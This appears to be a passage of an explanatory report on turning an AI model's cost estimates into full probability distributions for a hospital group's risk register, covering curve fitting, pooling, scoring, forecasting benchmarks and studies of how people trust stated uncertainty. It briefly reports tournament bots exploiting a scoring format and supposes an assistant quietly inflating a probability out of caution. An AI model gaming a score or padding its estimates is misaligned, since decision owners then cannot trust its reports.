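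The chance of running out rises fairly slowly because £2m is not far above the P50, which stays at £1.0m throughout. The average shortfall across all slips, including those the fund can cover, grows much more, from £0.33m if the assistant's range is right to about £1.2m if its true coverage is 60%. The £1.2m figure depends heavily on the most expensive slips, which the lognormal distribution may exaggerate. If the contract limits how long the group must keep paying for the old system, the true figure could be much lower.

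## From a range to a full distribution

A full distribution for the cost of a late go-live shows the hospital group the chance of passing £2m, the average cost and how expensive the worst slips could be, none of which its P10, P50 and P90 show. The group can also use the distribution to combine this risk with others. To get one, it can fit a curve to the three percentiles or ask the assistant for a whole distribution.

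### Fitting a curve to three percentiles

The lognormal curve from the earlier calculations fits well only if the P90 is about as many times the P50 as the P50 is the P10. Here both ratios are about three. The curve has two parameters, μ and σ, which are the mean and standard deviation of the cost's logarithm:

μ = ln(P50) = ln(1.0) = 0

σ = ln(P90 ÷ P50) ÷ 1.28 = 0.86

mean cost = P50 × e^(σ²/2) = £1.0m × e^0.37 = £1.44m

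The register's exposure rating of £0.3m understates the average loss because it uses the median cost. With the mean cost, the figure is 30% × £1.44m, or £0.43m.

The same curve gives the 21% chance that a slip will cost more than £2m. On the logarithmic scale, £2m is ln(2) ÷ 0.86, or 0.81, standard deviations above the median, and 21% of a bell curve lies above that point. This narrows the chance that the fund runs out from 3–15% to about 6%, but that figure still depends on the 30% chance of a slip. The assistant's estimates of that 30% ranged from 20% to 45% across repeated runs, which would give a 4% to 9% chance that the fund runs out.

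It also depends on the choice of curve. A log-logistic curve can pass through the same three percentiles, and it gives a chance of 1 ÷ (1 + x²) that a slip will cost more than x million pounds.

| If go-live slips | Lognormal | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | £1.44m | £1.57m |
| Chance of passing £2m | 21% | 20% |
| Chance of passing £5m | 3.0% | 3.8% |
| Chance of passing £10m | 0.4% | 1.0% |
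| Average cost of the worst tenth of slips | £4.8m | £6.2m |

The curves almost agree at £2m, which lies between two of the percentiles. At £10m they differ by a factor of nearly three, and the three percentiles give no reason to prefer either curve. If the finance director is worried about a £10m loss, the group needs evidence about losses of that size, such as a contract term that limits how long it must keep paying for the old system.

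### Why P90s do not add up

Suppose the hospital group has ten projects that have all slipped, each with this cost distribution. The ten P90s add up to £30m, but the P90 of the total is about £21m if the costs are independent, because a few projects may be very expensive but probably not all ten.

The means do add up, to £14.4m. If the costs are independent, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up too. The cost of one slip has a standard deviation of £1.50m, so the total for ten slips has a standard deviation of £1.50m × √10, or about £4.8m. A lognormal curve with this mean and standard deviation approximates the total well, and its P90 is about £21m. A £30m fund would be too small only about one time in 100, so a group that wanted P90 protection would be tying up about £9m more than it needed.

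Independence is often a poor assumption. If one supplier works on all ten projects, a staff shortage there would make all of them more expensive. The table shows what happens as the costs become more strongly correlated, using the same lognormal approximation.

| Correlation between any two costs | Mean of the total | Standard deviation | P90 of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | £14.4m | £4.8m | £21m |
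| 0.3 | £14.4m | £9.1m | £26m |
| 0.5 | £14.4m | £11.2m | £27m |
| 1 (all move together) | £14.4m | £15.0m | £30m |

Even a moderate correlation removes more than half of the saving from pooling the risks. The mean doesn't change, so a group that looked only at average losses would miss the problem.

Shared causes also affect how many projects slip. If each of the ten has a 30% chance of slipping, three will slip on average. If the projects are independent, there is a 3% chance that none will slip and almost no chance that all ten will. If they all depend on the same event at the supplier, there is a 70% chance that none will slip and a 30% chance that all ten will. The hospital group's register can list all ten under "Suppliers", but it has no column for how strongly they are linked.

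### Ways to get a distribution from a model

The group can ask the assistant for more percentiles. In one version of their OpenEstimate test, Renda and colleagues asked for the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th. Software can then join the points with a smooth curve. This works for lopsided distributions, and a finance director can check each number.

The assistant can also choose a type of curve and state its parameters. A lognormal takes only two numbers, but they are easy to get wrong because μ is the logarithm of the median. OpenEstimate warned models in its prompt that setting μ to 30 for a $30 item would imply a median of about $10 trillion. The correct value is ln(30), or about 3.4.

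Renda and colleagues compared these two methods with a third, in which the model gave a mean and a standard deviation. The choice of method made no important difference for either model they tried, o4-mini or GPT-4o, so the hospital group might as well use percentiles, which are the easiest to check.

Pooling combines the distributions of several models. Two common methods give different results. Suppose a second assistant estimates a cost three times as high, with a P10 of £1.0m, a P50 of £3.0m and a P90 of £9.0m. Averaging each percentile gives a range from £0.67m to £6.0m. Averaging the two models' probabilities at each cost gives a wider range, from about £0.46m to £6.5m. The second method is usually safer when models differ on how high the cost will be, because it keeps both models' estimates. The first assistant gives a 21% chance that the cost will exceed £2m and the second gives 68%,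 so the second method gives a pooled chance of about 45%.

The assistant can also write and run a simulation. For a late go-live, the program might draw a delay from the supplier's 20 past installations, draw a monthly cost for the old system, multiply them, and repeat this 10,000 times. Anyone who can read the code can check its assumptions. The simulation can also include causes that affect several projects, for example by drawing once per repetition whether the supplier is short of staff and applying the result to every project. Code that draws each project's delay separately treats the delays as independent, even if nobody intended that.

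With 10,000 runs, the simulated chance of passing £2m would be within about one percentage point of the exact result for those assumptions, but the number of runs doesn't make the assumptions any better.

A program is also a convenient way to apply a standard statistical method to a long series of past figures, such as monthly staff costs. In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) find no proof that language models extend a series of numbers more accurately than specialised forecasting models. They cite a study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it. They see more value in language models when the useful evidence is in text, such as a policy announcement that has not yet affected the figures.

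### Why the spread of repeated answers is not the uncertainty

Asking a model the same question many times and treating the answers as a distribution can also understate uncertainty. If someone asks a good model 100 times how many heads to expect in ten coin flips, it will answer "five" every time, but the actual number will differ from five about three times in four.

The hospital group has the same problem. In five runs, the assistant's median cost was between £0.9m and £1.1m. If the finance director took that as the range for the cost, a fund of £1.2m would look safe, but about four slips in ten would cost more. The narrow spread shows only that the assistant keeps arriving at a similar median. A wide spread might have reflected different assumptions in each run, which is also not the same as uncertainty about the cost.

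The way developers train models can reduce the spread further. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, point out that a common training method scores each numerical answer by its squared distance from the truth. For a set of repeated answers, the average penalty is:

average squared error = (average answer − truth)² + variance of the answers

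Any variation between answers adds to the penalty, so training pushes the model towards giving the same number each time, even when the quantity is very uncertain.

Something similar happens with answers in words. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, give the example of a patient with a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, who could have appendicitis or a kidney stone. A model trained to give the single best answer may name the same condition repeatedly. When the researchers took three separate answers from such a model, only about 60% were distinct, in both a medical diagnosis test and a general knowledge test with key information missing.

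For these reasons, the group should ask for a distribution in each answer. Repeated runs are still useful for checking whether that distribution is stable.

### Scoring a whole distribution

Xu and colleagues match the scoring method to the form of the forecast. The Brier score suits the probability of an event, and "pinball loss" suits individual percentiles. For a full distribution, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

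CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here y is the actual cost, F(x) is the forecast chance that the cost will be x or less, and 1[x ≥ y] equals 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. For each x, the squared difference between F(x) and 1[x ≥ y] is the Brier score for the forecast that the cost will be no more than x. The integral adds up these scores over all possible costs. Lower scores are better, and the result is in the same units as the forecast.

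If a forecast is a single number, its CRPS is its distance from the actual value. That makes it easy to compare the lognormal curve with the assistant's original answer of "about £1m", if we treat that answer as exactly £1.0m.

| Actual cost | CRPS for the lognormal | CRPS for exactly £1.0m |
|---|---|---|
| £1.0m | £0.22m | £0 |
| £1.5m | £0.32m | £0.50m |
| £4.0m | £2.12m | £3.00m |
| Average over many slips, if the lognormal is right | £0.66m | £0.88m |

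The single figure scores better only when the cost turns out very close to £1.0m. Like the interval score, CRPS is a proper score, which rewards honest forecasts, but it also depends on the shape of the distribution inside the range and how far the tails extend.

### OpenEstimate

OpenEstimate has 178 questions about averages and proportions in three data sets on wages, company finance and health. One is about the average weight of adults with diabetes whose blood mercury level is within a certain range. The researchers chose the conditions that define each group at random, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answer and has to work from related knowledge.

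The models had no search tools. Renda and colleagues compared each model's distribution with one based on five randomly chosen records from the relevant group, such as five patients. The table shows the model's CRPS divided by the CRPS of the five-record distribution, so a ratio above 1 means the model did worse.

| Model | Company finance | Health | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.01 | 1.17 | 2.42 |
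| o3-mini | 0.99 | 1.35 | 3.17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.04 | 1.65 | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.86 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.13 | 2.76 | 4.56 |

Only one of these 15 results is better than an estimate from five records, and by just 1%. The models did relatively well on company finance, perhaps because a few huge companies can make five records a poor guide too. The models' estimates tended to be too high, with the true value falling in the lowest quarter of their distributions more than 25% of the time.

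A model's own uncertainty was an unreliable guide to its errors. Models tended to give wider distributions on health questions where their errors were larger, but they did not do this consistently for wages or company finance. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

The distributions were more useful when combined with data. Renda and colleagues started with o4-mini's distribution and updated it with the five records. The updated distribution did better than the estimate from the records alone about 70% of the time in all three subjects. With 30 records, it still did better 82% of the time for company finance and 71% for wages, but only half the time for health.

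The hospital group can borrow the idea for the length of the delay. Suppose the assistant expects an average delay of two months and the supplier's list of 20 installations gives an average of one month. If the assistant's estimate is worth about five records, as in OpenEstimate, the combined estimate is:

(5 × 2 months + 20 × 1 month) ÷ 25 = 1.2 months

The weight of five is only a rough starting point, since nobody has measured it for software projects.

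### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which AI systems ("bots") submit a probability for each yes/no question and a full distribution for each numerical one. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) covers 173 bots and 297 questions. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus chose for their record on the site, answered 99 of the same questions. One numerical question asked for the average US petrol price in April 2026, which turned out to be $4.103 a gallon.

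Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their performance on other questions, to keep the comparison fair, and combined their forecasts into a team forecast. It did the same for the ten professionals. For numerical questions, it averaged the distributions, as in the second pooling method above.

The head-to-head score for a yes/no question that turns out "yes" is:

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ professional team's probability)

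If the bots said 60% and the professionals 50%, the bots would score 18. The score for a numerical question depends on how much probability each team placed around the actual value. A score of zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. Metaculus gives these averages:

| Question type | Second quarter of 2025 | Spring 2026 | Questions in spring 2026 |
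|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | −14.8 | −2.5 | 63 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.0 | 9 |
| Numerical (continuous) | −23.2 | +3.5 | 21 |
| All questions | −20.0 | −1.3 | 99 |

(The last row includes six more numerical questions with a limited set of possible answers.)

The bots went from a clear loss on numerical questions to a narrow lead, but 21 questions is a very small sample. The 21 scores add up to about 73 points, so one question where the bots did extremely well could account for the entire lead. Metaculus gives no confidence interval for this result and advises readers not to rely heavily on comparisons by question type.

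The format can also create advantages that have little to do with forecasting. Some bots put spikes of probability on whole numbers when only whole numbers were possible, as in a question about how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month. Professionals couldn't easily do this because they had to draw their curves on a screen. Metaculus calls a forecast with these spikes a "porcupine distribution" and changed the scoring of such questions when it noticed. The site also rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability within the question's limits, so bots escape the penalty for their worst answers. The professionals' screen doesn't allow forecasts that bad either.

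The next tournament was even closer. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, Wilson (2026) reports an average score of −0.26 for the bot team across all question types. A gap that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935), as could the improvement since spring. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in spring.

ForecastBench, another test that compares AI models with skilled people, has so far covered probabilities of events, not distributions of amounts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) announced plans to add quantile questions in autumn 2026. These questions, which forecasters answer with percentiles, should provide a larger test of the skill the hospital group needs.

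The claim of parity has weaknesses. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer models. Some of its questions also come from prediction markets, and entrants receive the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 entrants had scored worse than that price by August 2026 and that no entrant had reliably beaten it, nor had the superforecasters' median forecast. A system could therefore rank highly on the market questions by staying close to the price, but that wouldn't help it forecast a hospital's late go-live, which has no published market price.

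### Why the bots do better than single models

These results seem to conflict with the coverage tests, in which most models gave ranges that were too narrow. Better models alone don't explain the difference. Nine of the ten best-placed bot makers who answered a Metaculus survey had used GPT-5.4 in the spring tournament. In QuantSightBench, the same model's 90% ranges contained the true value only 75.3% of the time.

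Part of the answer is the system around the model. According to its maker, the winning bot runs several research tools in parallel, builds its distributions from percentiles and spikes, and combines several runs. Metaculus entered 65 simpler bots, which mostly did one search, used a standard prompt and averaged five forecasts. The best of these came 18th out of 173. A year earlier, the best simple bot had come second out of 96. Metaculus also ran eight models at both a standard and a higher reasoning setting, and all eight scored better with more reasoning.

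Pooling gave the bot team another advantage. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the professionals in spring, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. If each bot's distribution is too narrow but the bots disagree about the centre, averaging their distributions produces a wider one, which corrects some of the overconfidence. Adding weak bots undoes the benefit. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08, far below the top ten.

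FutureSearch, which builds forecasting systems, has a larger set of results on its own benchmark. Its systems answered 371 numerical questions using a fixed collection of web pages from before the outcomes were known. Their answers were scored on a measure similar to CRPS, where lower is better.

| System | Score on numerical questions |
|---|---|
| FutureSearch's combination of several runs | 0.123 |
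| Claude Opus 5 | 0.128 |
| GPT-6 Astra (low reasoning setting) | 0.130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.134 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.135 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.155 |

The combination came first, but its lead over Claude Opus 5 was much smaller than the gap between the strongest and weakest single models. Choosing a good model may therefore matter more than combining models. The benchmark includes no human forecasters, and its score doesn't show how often the 80% ranges contained the true value.

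The Metaculus tournament scores don't show that the bots' ranges were well calibrated either, because they compare one team with another, and two teams whose ranges were equally too narrow would tie. They show only that the bots' distributions were about as good as the professionals'.

The hospital group can copy some of the bots' methods by giving two or three strong models the same documents, asking each for percentiles and averaging the resulting distributions. This would not match a tournament-winning system, because bots can look up news about petrol prices, but much of what determines the hospital's costs is in private contracts or known only to the supplier's staff.

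### Training models to give distributions

Developers could also deal with the problem during training, by rewarding a model for the quality of its distribution. Park and colleagues did this with a small open model, Qwen3-4B. During training, the model gave 12 answers to each question, and its reward was based on the CRPS of the whole set. For K answers, this is:

CRPS = average distance from the truth − (sum of distances between all ordered pairs ÷ 2K²)

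The first part rewards answers for being close to the truth, and the second rewards them for differing from one another, so the model is no longer penalized for giving varied answers when it is uncertain. Each answer then gets credit for how much it improves the set.

In their example, the true value is 5 and the model answers 3, 4 and 8. Judged separately by squared error, 8 is the worst answer. But the other two are both too low, so including 8 makes the set much more informative. By the CRPS formula, removing 8 would worsen the score by 0.36, the same as removing 4, while removing 3 would worsen it by only 0.11, so 8 gets more credit than 3 despite being further from the true value.

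Park and colleagues tested the method on five data sets, two on the performance of computer code and three on the properties of molecules. They applied the same statistical recalibration to every method, then measured how far the coverage of 90% ranges was from 90%.

| Training method | Average coverage error for 90% ranges |
|---|---|
| Reward based on squared error | 42 percentage points |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers | 15 percentage points |
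| Reward based on CRPS | 3 percentage points |

The predictions also became more accurate on all five data sets. The spread between repeated answers from a model trained this way is a useful indicator of uncertainty, but that is not a safe assumption for an ordinary assistant.

A proper score doesn't guarantee an improvement, however. When Park and colleagues used CRPS or pinball loss to train a separate numerical output instead of the model's written answers, the predictions were less accurate than with the squared-error reward.

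Puri and colleagues applied a related method to questions answered in words. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to list several different answers, each with a confidence score, and added a Brier-type penalty for scores that didn't match the results. The model found more of the correct answers, and its confidence scores were better calibrated for the set of answers as a whole. In the medical test, though, its first answer was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a similar model trained to give one answer and a confidence score.

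Both studies trained small models on narrow tasks with known answers. The code-performance tasks had 6,000 training examples each, and the medical task had 25,000. A hospital group with 19 finished projects can't train a model this way. A developer could try it with forecasts from many organisations, but neither study tested whether the skill carries over from molecules or medical diagnoses to the cost of a late software project.

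## What decision owners do with a stated uncertainty

The hospital group's finance director can now see a 30% chance of a late go-live, a cost range of £0.33m to £3.0m and a 6% chance that the £2m contingency fund runs out. These figures could lead to a better decision about the fund, or just make the director trust the assistant less. Trust and decision quality need separate tests, because people can trust a forecast and still use it badly.

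### What a range does to trust

Many scientists and officials worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, in which giving a numerical range reduced trust very little.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about UK unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. Some saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or read that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. They then rated their trust on a seven-point scale.

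| Version | Trust in the figure | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Figure with a verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across the four online experiments, the range lowered trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations and the verbal warning lowered it by 0.55. The fifth experiment ran on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers who saw "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" thought the figure was less certain than readers who saw "3.9%" did, but they trusted it just as much.

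People noticed that there was a range but paid little attention to its width. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the unemployment range, readers' sense of how uncertain the figure was did not change significantly. The finance director might react similarly if the group corrected for the assistant's past errors by widening its cost range from £0.33m–£3.0m to £0.19m–£5.3m. It would help to tell the director that this raises the estimated chance of a shortfall from 6% to about 9%.

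These experiments used official statistics about the past and present. People may react differently to an AI model's forecast, and it would be reasonable for them to lose some trust in the model if outcomes fall outside its ranges too often.

### Better decisions with weather forecasts

In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) had participants play the manager of a road maintenance company, who could pay for salting or risk a penalty if the roads froze. Participants given a numerical uncertainty estimate with the overnight temperature forecast made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those given only a temperature.

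The estimate also limited the damage from poor forecasts. As forecast errors grew, people who saw only a temperature became reluctant to act on it, and this effect was weaker among those who also saw the uncertainty. Advice on whether to salt the roads did not improve decisions by itself. People made the best decisions when they had both the advice and the uncertainty estimate.

This is the best evidence that the hospital group should report the chance of a shortfall as well as a cost. But the finance director has a harder problem than the road managers did. They knew what salt and penalties would cost, while nobody has told the finance director what running out of money mid-project would cost the group.

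### Experiments with AI answers and advice

A model may have useful information about its reliability that never reaches the user. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 301 people in the United States saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, each with an explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

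The models' internal probabilities were higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. On multiple-choice questions, participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy.

Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them spot mistakes. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median length of 115 words, and its short ones 34. Across all three models, people who read long explanations ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time, compared with 57% for those who read only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", a difference too small to be meaningful. An assistant that adds three paragraphs of background to a 30% estimate may therefore lead people to trust it more than they should.

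Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared when the probability was low. Participants judged these answers more accurately, but their own answers did not improve, mostly because they lacked the knowledge to do better than the model. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. A warning about a doubtful answer is useful only if the reader can act on it, as the finance director can by having someone call the supplier's other customers.

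Later experiments add some detail:

- In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people rated their confidence in decisions they made with AI advice. The average was about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI system's certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Explaining the uncertainty made no difference to their confidence or to how much they said they relied on the system.
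- *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) has the setting closest to the hospital group's. Participants were more confident in their decisions when the display left out the uncertainty. The sample was very small, and lower confidence may have been the right response.
- In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants played hiring managers. They knew how well each candidate's personality fitted the job, which the model did not. Seeing the model's reasoning made them trust it more but use their own knowledge less, even though they had made a decision of their own first.
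- Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, describes an experiment in which 440 people saw a supposed AI estimate that contradicted their own. Their confidence fell, and it fell most among those who rejected the advice. The researchers had scripted the estimates, and there was no comparison group without advice.

The hiring result matters most for a risk register. The programme director may have heard that the supplier's lead engineer has just resigned, and a well-argued estimate of 30% could discourage anyone from mentioning it.

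Evidence about working managers is scarce. The hiring managers were participants playing a role, and so were the city managers in the forecasting game in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026). None of these experiments tracked what decision owners did with an AI model's probability for one of their own projects.

### Does a number imply a method?

The strongest case against letting an assistant state probabilities concerns what readers assume about them. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty*", makes the argument about AI researchers who put the chance that AI kills everyone at 20%. Applied to an assistant, it goes like this:

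1. Most probabilities that people come across, such as rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls, come from a known procedure.
2. A reader who gets a probability from an apparent expert therefore assumes that a procedure produced it.
3. An assistant can write "30%" without using any data or doing any calculation.
4. The reader then gives the figure more weight than it deserves, and it misleads them even if it is the assistant's best estimate.

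Valentine compares this to a financial adviser who puts the chance of a portfolio going bust at 0.05% and later admits to having guessed. The client would be angry, even if the adviser really believed the figure. The client had good reason to expect more than a report of the adviser's belief, so the adviser can't defend the figure by saying that's all a probability is.

The worry is an old one. A 2007 US intelligence estimate avoided numbers because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether numbers have this effect on 407 national security officials, most of them military officers. The officials read about proposed operations, with the chances given either in words or as percentages. One group of 199 considered a hostage rescue and gave these average ratings on a seven-point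 scale:

| | Chances in words | Chances in numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the rescue | 5.33 | 4.52 |
| Support for waiting for more information | 3.14 | 4.11 |

When the officials saw numbers, they were less ready to act and more interested in further information, the opposite of what we would expect if numbers had created an illusion of rigour. The other 208 officials, who read about three operations, were also more willing to wait when they saw numbers, though their overall support for acting hardly changed.

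This weakens the last step of the argument but doesn't refute it. The estimates came from intelligence analysts in both versions, so the officials may have assumed that the verbal estimates also rested on a method. The experiment also didn't show that the more cautious decisions were better. It didn't include an AI model, whose fluent explanations might suggest a method more strongly than a bare percentage would.

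The rest of the argument is plausible. An assistant can produce a figure that has no basis, and the hospital group can respond in three ways.

The finance director can see what a figure is based on when it is reported as "30%, because six of the supplier's 20 earlier installations were late" or "30%, the assistant's judgement, no calculation". Valentine warns that such explanations tend to get lost when other people quote the number, so the method should be in the same document as the number, and ideally in the same sentence.

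The assistant's account of its method isn't enough. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that a model that has committed to an answer may then write whatever explanation best fits that answer. A count or a spreadsheet that someone else can check is much better evidence.

A good track record is worth reporting alongside a model's figure because it can justify some trust even when nobody understands how the model produced the figure. But people may not make full use of a record. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants learned that an AI system had been right about 76% of the time. They answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own and 49.8% after seeing its answers. Copying every answer would have scored about 76% if the system had performed as usual. Explanations didn't improve accuracy (48.8%), though participants' confidence rose. The experiment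 was small, with about 27 participants, a number inferred from its published statistics.

An organisation could instead set a rule for how much weight to give the record. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes a formula that gives an AI system more authority as the quality of its evidence improves. In the paper's tests, changing only the system's stated confidence had little effect on its authority. The tests evaluated the formula, so they don't show whether managers would follow it.

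Valentine also suggests using words instead of a number, quoting a survey or declining to give a figure. But the finance director still has to choose the size of the fund, and without a figure from the assistant will have to rely on a private guess, which may be no better. In a second experiment by Friedman and colleagues, people who estimated probabilities as numbers were more overconfident than those who used words, especially if they were poor at estimating.

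Training may reduce overconfidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly reduced it in a study of 1,894 national security officials.

An assistant with no basis for estimating a probability can still say how high that probability would have to be to change the decision. On the wider cost range, about 30% of slips would cost more than £2m. If the finance director wants the chance of a shortfall to stay below 10%, the fund is large enough as long as the chance of a slip is below about one in three. The finance director then only has to judge whether the chance of a slip is above or below that level.

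The hospital group can report its 30% because it comes from a count of past installations. The cost percentiles have a weaker basis, so the group should label them as the assistant's judgement and report how often its past ranges were right.

### The estimate and the risk the group will accept

Whether a 6% chance of running out of money is acceptable depends on how much risk the group has decided to take, which risk managers call its risk appetite. The assistant can estimate how likely a fund of a given size is to run out, but the finance director has to choose the limit.

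The table shows how large the fund needs to be for four possible limits. It uses the 30% chance of a slip and the lognormal cost curve, first with the assistant's own range and then with the wider one.

| Highest acceptable chance of a shortfall | Fund needed, assistant's range | Fund needed, wider range |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.4m | £1.8m |
| 5% | £2.3m | £3.5m |
| 3% | £3.0m | £5.3m |
| 1% | £4.8m | £10.9m |

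Evidence about the assistant's past ranges can help the group choose between the columns. The choice of row depends on what else the money could pay for and how much harm a shortfall would do, so evidence about the project cannot settle it.

If the finance director asks "Is £2m enough?", the assistant has to decide what chance of a shortfall is acceptable before it can answer. A cautious model might answer no and a bolder one yes, even though both estimate a 6% chance of a shortfall. The finance director might well think the models disagreed about the project.

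Models seem to differ in how boldly they act at the same level of perceived danger. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models and 100 people three tasks: flying a drone in wind, assessing emergency patients and investing money. In each task, the model rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a five-point scale from cautious to aggressive. They then compared different models' decisions at the same danger rating.

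Five of the six models kept the same order, from most cautious to most aggressive, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the most aggressive with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks. The models' attitudes covered a much narrower range than people's.

This analysis doesn't perfectly separate perceived danger from attitude. A danger rating of 60 is not a 60% probability, and two models may use the scale differently. A model that gives high ratings to mild dangers would look bold even if it acted exactly like the others.

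Other studies also find that models choose differently from people or from one another. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025), ChatGPT-4o and o1-mini were generally more risk-averse than real survey respondents when choosing between lotteries. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models mostly took fewer risks under greater pressure, but differed in how they adapted.

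Users can't easily detect or correct these attitudes. *Understanding How AI Performs in High-Risk Situations* (gHale, 2026) reports that when experts read the models' decision logs without knowing which model was which, their risk rankings differed significantly from the models' behaviour. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) found that further training changed a model's risk preferences more reliably than prompt instructions did. Telling the assistant to "be prudent" is therefore a poor substitute for setting a limit, and a new version of the model could give different advice on an unchanged project.

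These studies measured choices, so they don't show that a cautious model also states higher probabilities. If one did, the group could pay for caution twice. Suppose the assistant raises its estimate of a slip from 30% to 40% out of caution, and the finance director, who doesn't know this, applies a 5% limit. With the assistant's cost range, the fund would need to be £2.7m instead of £2.3m.

The hospital group should ask for the chance of a shortfall at several fund sizes and tell the assistant not to add a safety margin. If it also wants a recommendation, it should supply the limit by asking which fund size keeps the chance of a shortfall below 10%.

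### A complete entry

The entry below collects the hospital group's figures. The last column shows how well supported each field is. "Practice" means an existing standard or profession already uses something similar, and "proposal" means the field is a suggestion without direct experimental support.

| Field | The hospital group's entry | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Event and date | Go-live happens after 31 March 2027 because the supplier moves the data late | Practice |
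| Probability and house word | 30% (unlikely) | Experiments with readers |
| Extra cost if late | P10 £0.33m, P50 £1.0m, P90 £3.0m; 80% range after correction for past errors: £0.19m to £5.3m | Practice; tests of the correction on AI models |
| Chance of passing the £2m contingency | About 9% (6% without the correction) | Experiments with weather forecasts |
| Confidence level and reasons | Delay: low, because the only record of past delays comes from the supplier. Cost: moderate, because the contract and staff costs support similar figures | Practice |
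| Method and model version | Delay: six late installations out of 20. Cost: assistant's judgement from the contract and staff costs. Model X 3.1, five runs, 4 December 2026 | Proposal |
| Past coverage | 11 of 19 earlier 80% ranges contained the actual cost (58%) | Proposal |
| What would change the estimate | Calls to the supplier's other customers, probably to 20% or 50%; a trial data transfer, to 15% | Practice |
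| Who accepted it | Programme director: the estimate. Finance director: a chance of a shortfall of up to 10%, fund stays at £2m. 7 December 2026 | Proposal |

Putting a number beside a probability word has the strongest support, from several experiments on how people read probabilities. The weather experiments support giving the chance of a shortfall, but they involved a different kind of decision and no AI model. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, argue for keeping probability and confidence separate, as US intelligence analysts already do.

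The fields for method and past coverage are meant to answer the objection that a number implies a method. They may not work as well as intended, since the people who knew about the AI system's 76% record only partly used it. The group can get more from the record by correcting the figures for it, so the entry leads with 9% and gives the uncorrected 6% in brackets.

The last field has two names because each person signs for something different. The programme director confirms that 30% is a fair estimate. Before signing, they should write down anything relevant that the assistant didn't know, such as the engineer's resignation. The finance director accepts the remaining risk. If one signature covered both, nobody could later tell whether a shortfall came from a poor estimate or from a risk the group had knowingly taken.

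No study has tested an entry like this as a whole. Its length may be a weakness, because longer explanations made people more confident in AI answers without making them better at judging those answers. The register row should hold only the event, the probability, the cost range, the chance of a shortfall, the confidence level and the names. The rest can go in the risk detail record.

The recorded limit also shows when the group needs to reconsider. If the calls to other hospitals raise the chance of a slip to 50%, the chance of a shortfall rises to 15%, above the 10% the finance director accepted. Staying within the limit would take a fund of about £3.0m, so the finance director would have to find another £1m or accept a higher risk.
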